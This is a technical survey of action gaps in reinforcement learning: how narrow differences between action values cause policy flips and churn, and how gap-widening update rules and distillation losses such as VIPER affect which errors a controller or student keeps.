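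The evidence from Atari video games is weaker. Van Seijen and colleagues tested LogDQN, a deep Q-network that uses this method, on 55 games that repeated the previous action 25% of the time. They report strong performance at its best discount factor, which was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary network. Discount factors of 0.1 and 0.5, where evening out the gaps should matter most, didn't improve the overall results on the six games used for tuning. They suspect that other effects contributed to the method's success, and that some settings inherited from the ordinary network don't suit such low discount factors.

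### Faster decisions, narrower gaps

Gaps also shrink when a controller decides more often, and the derivation in *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* is short. During a time step of length δt, the controller collects a reward proportional to δt, and the state moves a distance proportional to δt. If values change smoothly from state to state, everything the action can influence is therefore proportional to δt:

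Q(s, a) = V(s) + δt × A(s, a) + terms that shrink faster than δt.

A(s, a), the *rescaled advantage*, is the rate at which the action gains or loses value per second. For the vehicle on the open road, keeping straight has an A of 0 and drifting right has an A of −0.2. The table shows what happens if each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every decision:

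| Decisions per second | Gap | Chance of a flip | Value lost per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 8% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 44% | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 49% | 0.099 |

Each flip causes a smaller loss, but flips become so common that the loss per second grows sixfold. It levels off at 0.1, the same as for a driver who chooses between the two actions by tossing a coin.

The proposed remedy, Deep Advantage Updating, has a network learn V and A separately. The program subtracts the best action's A from every action's A, so that the best action always scores zero, and multiplies A by δt only when it needs an ordinary action value. It also makes the learning rates proportional to δt. On simulated tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and walking on four legs, this method performed reasonably across a wide range of time steps, while a standard method, deep deterministic policy gradient, got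 worse or more erratic as the steps became shorter. However, noise dominated the results for balancing a pole on a cart, and the new method's performance still depended on the time step when it controlled a running animal.

The animal can get stuck moving on its head or its back, so two nearly identical states can lead to very different outcomes, and values jump at the boundary between them. The proof doesn't apply at such a jump, where the gap stays wide however short the time step is. The same should be true of a vehicle heading for a pillar. While the vehicle can still swerve later, driving straight for another hundredth of a second barely lowers the expected return. At the last point where it can swerve, the gap jumps to about 100. A controller with a short time step therefore passes through many states with narrow gaps as it approaches the pillar, but its safety depends on its value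 estimates at that last point, where the gap is wide.

*Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows a limit of this remedy when the environment itself is random. It considers the whole probability distribution of the return instead of its average. As the time step h shrinks, the difference between two actions' average returns shrinks in proportion to h, but other differences between their distributions can shrink more slowly, in proportion to √h. Dividing by h keeps the averages apart but makes the random variation grow without limit. If we divide by √h instead, the variation stays constant, but the gap between the averages still shrinks to zero.

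In a simulated option-trading task, the method that divided by √h did best at every decision frequency except the two lowest, where it was close to the best. Three methods that estimated the rescaled advantage, including Deep Advantage Updating, were less reliable. Rescaling thus removes one source of wrong rankings but amplifies the noise in the data.

### How often the greedy action changes during training

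A researcher can count how often a network's greedy action changes without knowing the true gaps. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) did this on 15 Atari games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. They compared the greedy actions of a deep Q-network with those of the older copy that supplies its targets, using a batch of stored states, when the copy was exactly one update behind.

A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for one type of network and 6% for another. At a rate near 10%, the greedy action would change an average of about a million times per state over ten million updates. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000, compared with a measured value of about one.

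Most of these changes can't be improvements. In the game Pong, the greedy action kept changing in about 5% of states per update after the network was playing at an arguably optimal level. A low rate of change isn't a sign of good learning either. In Freeway, the two runs that failed completely had much less churn than the one that succeeded.

The researchers then removed possible causes one at a time. Fixing the training data made little difference, and neither did replacing the moving targets with observed returns. When they gave the network three copies of every action, it didn't switch mainly between copies, so duplicate actions weren't the explanation. Churn fell dramatically only when they replaced deep learning with a linear formula. Their best explanation is that updates are noisy and each one can shift a deep network's estimates in every state.

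As expected, churn was lower where the estimated gaps were wider. Advantage learning, which is designed to widen the gaps, reduced churn substantially, but it changes the whole learning process, so the comparison doesn't show that the wider gaps caused the reduction.

How much of the churn is harmless depends on the true gaps between action values. Schaul and colleagues could compute these gaps for Catch, a toy game in which a paddle moves under a falling ball. In most states, the actions are exactly tied because there is still time to reach the ball. In the other states, the paddle must move immediately, and a wrong move misses the ball. Long after the network had learned to play perfectly, nearly all the remaining churn occurred in tied states, and churn in the decisive states became increasingly rare.

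This supports the view that most flips are harmless, at least in a game where a network can train on every decisive state thousands of times. Churn can even help: Atari networks often learned well without deliberately random actions because the constant switching gave them varied experience. When the researchers also removed the switching, performance collapsed in most games.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how churn sustains itself in methods that train a separate network to choose actions: unintended changes in the values alter the policy, and changes in the policy then alter the values.

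### Training on correct targets

In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025) removed the errors in the training targets on the cart-pole task, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In each round of training, a small network learned the values of the previous round's policy using 20,000 steps recorded under a random policy, and the network's greedy actions became the new policy.

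Estimated targets gave the least stable results. Simulating the policy with a learned model of the cart gave better results, and simulating it with the cart's true equations gave the best, with targets correct to within 0.005. Even then, only 28 of 100 rounds produced a policy that kept the pole up for 5,000 steps from all 1,000 starting positions, and a successful policy could be followed by a useless one in the next round.

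Wissmann and colleagues then took the targets from a single round and trained 100 networks on them, varying only the random starting weights. The policies ranged widely in quality, and neither the training error nor the validation error predicted which would be good. This experiment directly supports the warning that average error is a poor guide to a policy's quality.

The researchers attribute the wrong ordering to the shape of the true values. When they changed the pole's angle slightly and held everything else fixed, the true value of the policy jumped up and down, although nothing in the simulation was random. The network could only fit a smooth curve through these jumps, so in some states it overestimated the value of one action and underestimated the other. They add that several wrong pushes in a row can bring the pole down quickly. This would let modest errors cause complete failure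 in closed loop, but they didn't measure the gaps between action values at the wrong pushes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the flips began where the two actions had nearly equal values.

The study's title is a question about Q-learning in general, but the experiments are too narrow to answer it. They use one task, one small network and data from a random policy. The jumps are in the values of the imperfect learned policies and two simple hand-written ones, and the best policy's values may be smoother. *NFQ2.0* (2025), which revisits cart-pole with a related algorithm, reports a much sturdier controller. When the researchers removed the controller's two strongest pushes without retraining, it swung the pole up less forcefully but balanced it as smoothly as before. Its next-best actions were good enough to replace the missing ones.

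### From test problems to deployed controllers

A deployed network usually no longer learns, so its greedy actions don't churn. But churn during training still affects which policy the developers deploy. If they stop training one update later, the network may act differently in several percent of states, so a safety test of one version doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same concern about separate training runs. Two runs can earn similar rewards but behave differently, so a developer who changes the reward function can't tell whether a change in behaviour came from the new function or from chance.

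If a problem has 20 states with two nearly equal actions each, small errors in the estimated values can produce over a million different policies, all of them almost optimal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this number by treating all actions within a small tolerance of the best one as equal and taking the first of them in a fixed order. For problems small enough for the values to fit in a table, they prove that a learner built on this rule returns, with high probability, a near-optimal policy from a list whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

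Hussing and colleagues' controller chooses actions at random, giving higher probability to those with higher estimated values. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it prefers them. They prove that if the temperature rises in proportion to the disagreement between two runs' estimates, the two policies stay within a fixed distance of each other. Suppose one run values keeping straight at 10.0 and drifting right at 9.8, while another values them at 9.85 and 9.90. Always choosing the higher-valued action would keep the first run straight and make the second drift right. At a temperature of 0.15, the runs keep straight 79% and 42% of the time, respectively. At 1.5, they do so 53% and 49% of the time, so the policies are more alike, but both choose between the two actions almost equally often.

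A single run has no access to the other runs, so the practical version trains two value networks side by side and raises the temperature only where they disagree. On 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the differences between runs by up to a factor of 100 and about halved the variance in their total reward. Learning was somewhat slower, but final performance stayed competitive.

Neither rule distinguishes a harmless near-tie from one where the estimates fail to reflect a danger. If a network wrongly rates turning into a wall as nearly equal to driving straight, a fixed order may select the turn in every run.

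The experiments on small problems show that certain mechanisms exist, and the chain and Catch also show where the flips occur, because the correct values are available for comparison. They can't show how often dangerous flips occur in a working vehicle or aircraft, which depends on how often it meets states with narrow gaps, how large its errors are there, and whether it can recover afterwards. Recovery is very easy early in a game of Catch, where a wrong move does no harm, and nearly impossible on the 50-state chain, where a single wrong action reduces the score to zero. Most real control tasks lie somewhere in between.

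## Training experiments with update rules that widen the gap

If narrow gaps make a controller's choices fragile, one remedy is to change the learning rule to widen the gaps. A rule can do this by lowering the values of inferior actions without changing the value of the best action. The same action still ranks highest, but by a larger margin.

### Four update rules

The ordinary rule is the *Bellman update*. It replaces the value of action a in state s with

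B(s, a) = reward + γ × (average of V over the next states),

where V(s) is the highest current estimate in state s. The result is the value of taking action a once and then choosing perfectly. Bellemare and colleagues call such values inconsistent, because a controller that picks an inferior action in some state will pick it again whenever that state returns. In their cake problem, for example, the ordinary value of eating assumes that the eater stops after one bite.

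Their *consistent Bellman operator* makes one change. When the next state is the same as the current one, the rule uses Q(s, a) instead of V(s), so the result is the value of repeating the action until the state changes. This is the same as subtracting a penalty from the ordinary update:

B(s, a) − γ × (probability of staying in s) × [V(s) − Q(s, a)].

*Advantage learning* subtracts a fixed fraction α of the same difference, whether or not the state repeats:

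B(s, a) − α[V(s) − Q(s, a)].

Leemon Baird proposed the method in 1999 for controllers that decide very often, whose action values are hard to tell apart. Bellemare and colleagues rewrote it as the formula above, which they expect to be more stable because it avoids dividing by a small number.

*Persistent advantage learning* uses the larger of two values: the advantage-learning result, and the reward plus the discounted value of repeating the action in the next state. An action is therefore not penalised if it will still be the best choice one step later, which favours policies that rarely switch actions.

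In the open-road example from the first section, keeping straight is worth 10.0 and drifting right 9.8, the discount factor is 0.9, and both actions lead back to the same state. Advantage learning with α = 0.5 leaves the value of keeping straight at 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0 = 10.0. It lowers the value of drifting right to 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 9.7. The next update subtracts half of the new 0.3 gap from 9.8, which gives 9.65. The value eventually settles at 9.6, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.4.

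| Rule | Drifting right after one update | Final value | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bellman update | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Advantage learning, α = 0.5 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Advantage learning, α = 0.9 | 9.62 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Consistent Bellman operator | 9.62 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

The final gap under advantage learning is the true gap divided by 1 − α. With the consistent operator, the final value of 8.0 equals the return of a vehicle that drifts right forever.

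The estimation errors from the first section no longer flip the vehicle's choice of action. Adding them to the final values for α = 0.5 gives estimates of 9.85 and 9.70, so the vehicle keeps straight.

However, the values of inferior actions then no longer predict rewards. With α = 0.9, the value of driving into the pillar at the fork falls from −90 to −990. An engineer who treats a wide estimated gap as a sign of safety would have to account for this stretching. A constant α also stretches every gap by the same factor, so it doesn't even out gaps of very different sizes as logarithmic Q-learning does.

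### When the best action stays best

Bellemare and colleagues prove that a rule preserves the best action if, for every set of values and some fixed α from 0 up to but not including 1, its result is

1. never higher than the ordinary update B(s, a), and
2. never lower than B(s, a) − α[V(s) − Q(s, a)].

Under these conditions, the highest value in each state converges to the correct one, inferior actions stay inferior, and no gap is narrower than the true gap in the limit. If several actions tie for best, at least one keeps its correct value. All the rules above meet both conditions. The researchers also give one-state examples in which a rule that breaks either condition converges to a wrong value, but they do not settle the case of α = 1.

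The theorem covers only the eventual values, not how they change during training. V(s) is the highest current estimate, so early in training the penalty can fall on the action that is truly best. The proof shows that the rule can't undervalue that action forever.

It also assumes that the program can represent the values exactly, as a table can. A network can only approximate them, and the resulting errors are the reason for wanting wider gaps. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the rules help a network.

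### A bicycle on a coarse grid

Bellemare and colleagues first tested the consistent operator on a simulated bicycle, which the controller must balance and ride to a goal one kilometre away. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride typically takes 50,000 steps or more, so a single action hardly affects the outcome.

The state consists of two angles, their rates of change, and the direction and distance of the goal. The program stored values on a grid with 10 points in each of these six dimensions, a million points in all, and interpolated between them. This grid is coarse for the task, because a cell spans 36 degrees of direction to the goal, while one step usually changes that direction by less than 0.2 degrees.

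The consistent operator took fewer rounds of updates than the ordinary rule to produce policies that balanced the bicycle and reached the goal. The ordinary rule's early policies circled the goal forever. On a coarser grid with 8 points per dimension, the ordinary rule never found a way to the goal, but the consistent operator did. Advantage learning and its persistent form, both with α = 0.1, also beat the ordinary rule, though they looked slightly less stable on the coarser grid.

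Every round updated all grid points at once, so the rules were all applied to the same states. Better exploration therefore can't explain the difference, though it might in a video game.

The consistent values probably improve the results because they better describe what the controller will do. The bicycle spends hundreds of steps inside one cell, where the interpolated values change little, so the controller tends to repeat its choice. An ordinary value reflects only a hundredth of a second of wrong steering, which does almost no harm. The consistent operator comes closer to measuring the harm of steering wrongly for as long as the bicycle stays near the same grid point.

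### Sixty Atari games

For the Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues kept the deep Q-network (DQN) and changed only its update rule. They chose α using five games and tested on 55 more. In the harder of two settings, the console repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one on 25% of frames. Each method had 100 million frames of training and ten runs per game.

Advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 of the 60 games and significantly lower on one, Atlantis. Persistent advantage learning scored significantly higher on 35 and significantly lower on one, James Bond. At the 99% confidence level, chance would produce fewer than one such difference in 60 comparisons on average, so these results are strong evidence that the rules raise scores.

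The second setting was DQN's original one, with no ignored actions, 200 million frames and three runs per game. The median gain over DQN was 8.4% for advantage learning and 9.1% for the persistent form, and the mean gains were 27.0% and 32.5%. The means are much higher because scores rose very sharply in a few games. In Wizard of Wor, for example, the best score rose from about 2,400 to 9,500 with advantage learning. Scores fell in other games, such as Chopper Command, where the best score dropped from about 8,200 to 5,400.

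A higher game score doesn't necessarily mean fewer disastrous choices, because a player can collect points faster while dying just as often. The experiment didn't measure how often a wrong action in a critical state ended a game.

### Whether the wider gap caused the gains

Bellemare and colleagues recorded a trained DQN playing one game of Space Invaders and computed each network's values throughout that game. Both new rules gave much wider gaps than DQN, but they also gave lower and more realistic values.

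The researchers suggest that the lower values reflect less overestimation. The Bellman update uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, especially when the actions are close in value. If two equally good actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the higher estimate is on average 0.056 above the true value. This excess falls to 0.005 with a gap of 0.2 and to 0.0001 with a gap of 0.4. The excesses feed into later targets and, with a discount factor of 0.99, can accumulate to about a hundred times their original size.

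Bellemare and colleagues hypothesize that the wider gap causes the gains partly by making the targets more accurate. The lower values don't prove this, because the new rules can only lower a target, and in a network that shares parameters among actions, lowering one action's value may also lower the others.

Networks can also overestimate action values for a reason unrelated to the gap. Chen and colleagues point out that consecutive states often have similar representations in a network, so raising an action's value in one state also raises it in the next. If that action is also the greedy one in the next state, the target rises too, which pushes the estimate up further. In the game Alien, they found that the action taken often matched the next state's greedy action throughout training.

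*Averaging* offers another explanation. On the open road, let D be the estimate for keeping straight minus the estimate for drifting right. Both actions lead to the same next state, so its value cancels, and each round of advantage learning gives

new D = 0.2 + α × old D + the error made in this round.

D is therefore a weighted sum of the differences computed in all earlier rounds. If the errors are independent from round to round, they partly cancel. With α = 0.9, the gap grows tenfold but the random error in D grows only 2.3-fold. If each estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of a flip is 8% under the ordinary rule, 0.7% with α = 0.5, and less than one in a billion with α = 0.9.

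Multiplying D by 1 − α would shrink the gap back to 0.2 without changing any decisions. So in this example the benefit comes from averaging, and the wider gap is a by-product. This fits the result of van Seijen and colleagues, who made every gap a hundred times wider by multiplying the rewards and saw almost no change. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) describes the same effect more generally. Under certain conditions, advantage learning is equivalent to penalizing each new policy for moving away from the previous one, and a policy trained with that penalty depends on the sum of all past action values, in which errors tend to cancel.

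Averaging doesn't reduce an error that is the same in every round, such as one caused by a network too small to represent the values. Suppose the network overrates drifting right by 0.3 each time. The ordinary rule ends with a gap of 0.1 in favour of drifting, and advantage learning with α = 0.9 ends with a gap of 1.0. Both rules make the same wrong choice, but it looks ten times more secure under advantage learning. The earlier calculation, in which advantage learning prevented the flip, added the error only once, to the finished values.

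In the Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues computed the penalty from the older copy of the network that supplies DQN's targets. When they computed the same penalty from the live network instead, the new rules performed worse.

Another method changes both the gaps and the values, so it doesn't isolate the cause of better performance either. Nagarajan and colleagues gave DQN a final layer that adds a multiple of the average output to each output. If the layer adds twice the average, for example, outputs of 3 and 1 become 7 and 5. The layer leaves the difference between actions unchanged but lets the network learn their shared value faster. Across 57 Atari games, with five runs each, it improved the overall score and matched DQN's best overall result within 40% of the training time. It also reduced overestimation in every game and widened the relative gap in most of them.

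The relative gap is the gap divided by the size of the average action value. It can rise simply because the values fall, so this result is weaker evidence of better-separated actions than it may seem. Nagarajan and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for the effect on either overestimation or the gaps.

### Widening the gap around a wrong action

The main objection to these rules is that they widen the gap in favor of whichever action currently has the highest estimated value. Early in training, that is often the wrong action, and the penalty then lowers the estimated value of the right one.

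In the open-road example, advantage learning takes longer to correct a wrong ranking. Suppose the network correctly values keeping straight at 10.0 but overvalues drifting right at 15.0. One ordinary update gives 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5 for keeping straight and 0.8 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.3 for drifting. Both values are still too high, but keeping straight now correctly ranks above drifting. Advantage learning with α = 0.9 subtracts 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the updated value of keeping straight, which leaves it at 10.0 against 14.3 for drifting. It takes 12 updates to correct the order.

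Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, turn this objection into a bound. Let Δ_k be the largest amount, over all states, by which the estimate for the truly best action falls short of the highest estimate after k updates. After K updates, the performance loss is at most

2γ/(1−γ) × [2γ^K × V_max + α × (Δ_{K−1} + γΔ_{K−2} + … + γ^{K−1}Δ_0)],

where V_max is the largest possible value. The first term is the usual one and fades as training continues. The second is the cost of advantage learning, and it is zero only if the truly best action had the highest estimate throughout. However, the analysis leaves out approximation errors, so the bound includes the cost of widening the gap but not the protection it is meant to provide.

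Their remedy, *clipped advantage learning*, applies the penalty only when the inferior action's value is close to the best one. It subtracts α[V(s) − Q(s, a)] if

(Q(s, a) − Q_low) / (V(s) − Q_low) ≥ c,

and otherwise makes an ordinary update. Q_low is a lower limit on the values, and c is a number between 0 and 1. In the example with estimates of 10 and 15, a lower limit of 0 gives a ratio of 0.67. With c = 0.8, the rule skips the penalty, and one update puts the actions in the right order. Once they are nearly equal, the penalty applies again and widens the correct gap. The clipped rule still meets both of Bellemare and colleagues' conditions.

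Zhang and colleagues compared the rules on a chain of 11 states where a move goes the intended way 70% of the time. The right half pays 1 per step, and most of the left half costs 1, but the left end pays 3, so going left is always best. After ten updates, advantage learning still preferred to go right in the middle of the chain and everywhere to the right of it. The final results, with a discount factor of 0.99, α = 0.99 and c = 0.9, were:

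| Rule | Updates until the policy was optimal | Average gap after 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bellman update | 78 | 1.65 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |

With α = 0.99, advantage learning widened the gap nearly a hundredfold, as predicted, but took 60 more updates to find the best policy. The updates used the chain's exact rewards and probabilities, so here too there were no errors for a wider gap to protect against.

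On six small video games with five runs each, advantage learning improved on DQN by 20.25% on average and the clipped version by 45.73%. Much of the difference comes from a simplified Breakout, where advantage learning scored 5% below DQN and the clipped version 92% above it. Without that game, the averages are about 25% and 36%. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, the two games where Zhang and colleagues measured the gaps, advantage learning had the widest gaps but the clipped version scored highest. The clipped version's gaps were between those of DQN and advantage learning.

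The appendix to *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* adds results for 12 full Atari games, with short training and three runs per game. The clipped version scored highest on eight, advantage learning on three and DQN on one. The researchers tuned c separately for each game, which favours the clipped version.

Clipping may work less well when failures carry large penalties. If a crash carries a penalty of 90, the lower limit must be −90 or less. With that limit, the estimates of 10 and 15 give a ratio of at least 100/105, or about 0.95, so the rule treats them as nearly equal and applies the full penalty to the right action. A value of c suited to a game whose lowest score is zero would clip almost nothing in the vehicle.

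### Later rules

More recently, researchers have mostly tried to limit the penalty. In *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning*, Iwaki (2025) applies it to every inferior action but caps its size. In the simplest case, the cap limits the error from a wrong greedy action to a constant, whereas the limit for ordinary advantage learning grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit for ordinary advantage learning is 200, while a cap of 1 lowers it to 1. Like Zhang and colleagues, Iwaki leaves approximation errors out of the analysis.

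Iwaki's experiments used continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. A separate network chooses the action, and the logarithm of the probability it gives to an action replaces the difference between Q and V. Without a cap, this term quickly grew much larger than the rewards, and the controller performed poorly on six simulated movement tasks. With a cap that rarely took effect, the controller beat two standard methods. Of the five caps compared, the one that kept only the term's sign did worst, which suggests that the relative sizes of the penalties matter. On five harder tasks with a simulated dog, the capped method tended to score higher than the one standard method tested, but the evidence was statistically weak.

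Other rules vary α during training. *A General Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) draws it at random for each update and proves that the best action stays best. Kadurha, Moutouo and Gaba (2025), in *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms*, replace the random number with one that shrinks to zero. They report higher average rewards than with the ordinary rule on three standard problems: driving a car out of a valley, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-part arm. Their proof that the best action stays best assumes that the policy is already improving, so it gives little assurance when the greedy action is wrong.

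Shrinking α toward zero also removes the wider gap. In the open-road formula, D returns to 0.2, its value under the ordinary rule, as α approaches zero. The finished controller therefore has no extra margin against later errors, so any improvement from this method must come from its effect on learning.

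## Distillation experiments: which errors the student is trained to avoid

In distillation, the teacher is already trained, so the student's targets stay fixed while it learns. A student smaller than its teacher still can't match it in every state. Which errors remain depends largely on the *loss*, the number that training is designed to minimize, and on the states in the training data.

### Accurate values, wrong choices

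The table compares two students of the same teacher in three states from the vehicle example. Each error is the student's estimate minus the teacher's value, and the errors follow the order of actions in the first column.

| State and teacher's values | Gap | Errors of student A | A's choice | Errors of student B | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road: straight 10.0, right 9.8 | 0.2 | −0.15, +0.10 | right (wrong) | −1, −1 | straight |
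| Fork: left 10, right 9.9, straight −90 | 0.1 | −0.10, +0.05, +0.10 | right (wrong) | +1, +1, +20 | left |
| Gate: straight 10, left −90, right −90 | 100 | +0.10, +0.10, −0.10 | straight | −5, +20, +20 | straight |

Student A's mean squared error is 0.011 and student B's is 154, yet A chooses wrongly in two of the three states and B in none. B's large errors don't affect its choices, because an estimate of −70 for hitting the pillar rules out that action just as −90 would. A's errors are tiny, but they occur between actions whose values differ by only 0.1 or 0.2.

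A's mistakes lose just 0.3 in total, so A is still a good driver. But a student with limited capacity has to accept some errors, and squared error is a poor guide to which ones. Correcting B's estimate for the pillar from −70 to −90 lowers the summed squared error by 400 but changes no decision, while removing both of A's errors on the open road lowers it by only 0.03 and corrects one decision.

### Three losses on Atari games

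*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) compared three losses on four Atari games. The teachers were deep Q-networks, and the students in this comparison had the same architecture.

- *Squared error on the values* adds up the squared differences between the teacher's and the student's outputs.
- *Imitation of the best action* treats the teacher's greedy action as the only right answer. The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that the student gives to that action.
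- *Matching a softmax* first turns the teacher's values into probabilities proportional to exp(value/τ), where τ is the temperature. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over actions of p_T × ln(p_T/p_S), where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. It is zero when the two agree.

The students' scores, as percentages of the teacher's, were:

| Game | Teacher's score | Squared error | Best action | Softmax, τ = 0.01 |
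|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 303.9 | 34% | 78% | 95% |
| Freeway | 25.8 | 99% | 101% | 103% |
| Pong | 16.2 | 94% | 95% | 101% |
| Q\*bert | 4,589.8 | 122% | 148% | 155% |

Training made the squared error small, but the scores were still poor. Rusu and colleagues attribute this to states where the greedy choice depends on a very small difference in value. Getting that difference wrong adds little to the squared error. Such states are common in Atari games because the player acts many times a second and rewards are often sparse. Imitating the best action has a different weakness. In a near-tie, the teacher's top-ranked action may be an accident of its training, but the student is still trained to copy it.

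This explanation fits the numbers, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The student trained with squared error scored far below the teacher only in Breakout, and a game score doesn't show where a student went wrong. The researchers also used these four games to tune the losses' parameters, which favours the softmax because it is the only one of the three losses with a temperature to tune.

The low temperature matters because the teacher's outputs are values. In image classification, where a trained network usually gives almost all the probability to one class, engineers raise the temperature so that the student also learns how the other classes rank. Action values that lie close together need the opposite treatment. The table gives the probability that the softmax assigns to the better of two actions:

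| Gap | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 50% | 52% |

The temperature therefore sets how large the gap between two actions must be before the student is trained to clearly prefer the better one. At a temperature of 0.01, the training target strongly favors the better action when the gap is 0.04, about the average that Wang and colleagues found in Seaquest, but gives the two actions nearly equal probability when the gap is 0.001. If the rewards were ten times larger, the temperature would have to be ten times higher to have the same effect.

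Sharpening preserves the order of the actions but discards how far apart their values are, a drawback these scores don't measure. At the fork, a temperature of 0.01 gives the left branch 99.995% of the probability, so the loss depends almost entirely on how much probability the student gives to going left. A student that puts 90% on the right branch and one that puts 90% on the pillar receive nearly the same loss, though taking the right branch lowers the return by 0.1 and hitting the pillar lowers it by 100.

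Small students did surprisingly well with this loss. Over ten games, students with a quarter of their teachers' parameters beat them on average, students with a fifteenth matched them, and the smallest, with 62,000 parameters, reached 84% of their teachers' performance. Capacity apparently limited the students less than the choice of loss did.

Practice has since moved away from parts of this method. Rusu and colleagues recorded all their training states while the teacher played. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) describes a shift towards letting the student play and training it on what the teacher would have done in the same states. Developers who distil language models often also reverse the KL divergence, according to *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026). The engineers who compressed the aircraft collision-avoidance table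 kept a squared error but made it asymmetric, to give more weight to errors that could reorder the actions.

### VIPER: weighting states by their action spread

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted students that a program could check exhaustively. They chose decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and end in an action. Their method, VIPER, works in rounds:

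1. The teacher controls the system in the first round, and the newest tree controls it in every later round.
2. For each state visited, the teacher supplies its preferred action and its action values.
3. The program adds these states to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a training set from the whole collection, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its action spread, V(s) − min Q(s, a).
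5. It fits a new tree to the drawn states with CART, a standard tree-building algorithm.

After the last round, the program keeps the tree that did best in validation. If the teacher outputs only action probabilities, the program uses their logarithms in place of the action values.

VIPER uses the spread because a student's shortfalls add up to its total loss. Bastani and colleagues prove this version of the loss identity, with the teacher in place of the best policy. Ideally, training would penalize the student by the shortfall of whichever action it picks. VIPER simplifies this by giving each state a single weight, the shortfall of the worst action, and applying it to any disagreement with the teacher.

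How this differs from weighting by the gap depends on the states where the two quantities diverge. Suppose the collection holds 970 states on the open road, 20 forks and 10 gates. Each kind of state then has the following share of the total weight:

| State | Gap | Spread | Share, unweighted | Share, weighted by gap | Share, weighted by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.2 | 0.2 | 97% | 16% | 6% |
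| Fork | 0.1 | 100 | 2% | 0.2% | 63% |
| Gate | 100 | 100 | 1% | 84% | 31% |

The simplest possible tree has no splits and always drives straight. This is correct on the open road and at the gate, but it hits the pillar at every fork. The tree's error is only 2% without weights and 0.2% with gap weights, so a tree builder limited to a few splits would gain little by using one to detect forks. With spread weights the error is 63%, and that split becomes the most valuable one.

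Weighting states by the spread between their best and worst action values can overstate how much an error matters. A tree that goes right instead of left at the fork loses 0.1, but training penalizes it by 100, as if it had hit the pillar. VIPER may therefore use some of the tree's questions to distinguish two good actions. The weights also depend on the teacher's value for the worst action, which is often its least reliable estimate.

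VIPER's guarantee depends on ε, the average spread-weighted error of the best available student on the collected states. Over a run of T steps, at least one student from the training rounds loses at most about T × ε more reward than the teacher, plus a term that barely grows with T. DAgger, the older method on which VIPER builds, counts all disagreements with the teacher equally. Its bound is u × T × ε, where ε is now the unweighted error and u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. If one mistake forfeits all later rewards, as when the pole falls in cart-pole, u grows in proportion to T and the bound in proportion to T². VIPER's ε is weighted by the spread, so its bound is better only if the student is accurate in critical states.

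Counting how often a student disagrees with its teacher can favour the worse student. Suppose a controller starts in the middle of a corridor, nine steps from either end. Moving down at the left end earns 30, and reaching the right end earns 29.5. The teacher walks left and then moves down. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher nine times but never moves down, so it earns nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees at every step but loses only 0.5. Adding up the shortfalls in action value instead favours the second student.

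The proof assumes a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so VIPER uses the proved method only as a heuristic. The evidence that it works in practice comes from experiments.

### Perfect scores and a missed ball

In Atari Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, Bastani and colleagues gave the trees the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. VIPER's smallest perfect tree had 769 nodes, counting both questions and answers, and DAgger's had 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. The researchers think VIPER's trees are smaller because they concentrate on critical states. This is plausible, but the tree sizes alone aren't enough to confirm it. In cart-pole, a tree with a single question kept the pole up for all 200 steps.

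In a toy version of Pong in which the paddle faces a wall, a tree with 31 nodes averaged a perfect 250 over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues then used a solver to search for starting positions from which the tree could lose. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The original network didn't fail from that position. The researchers traced the failure to a region where the tree took a clearly inferior action. After they added one question at the top of the tree, the solver proved that it never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.

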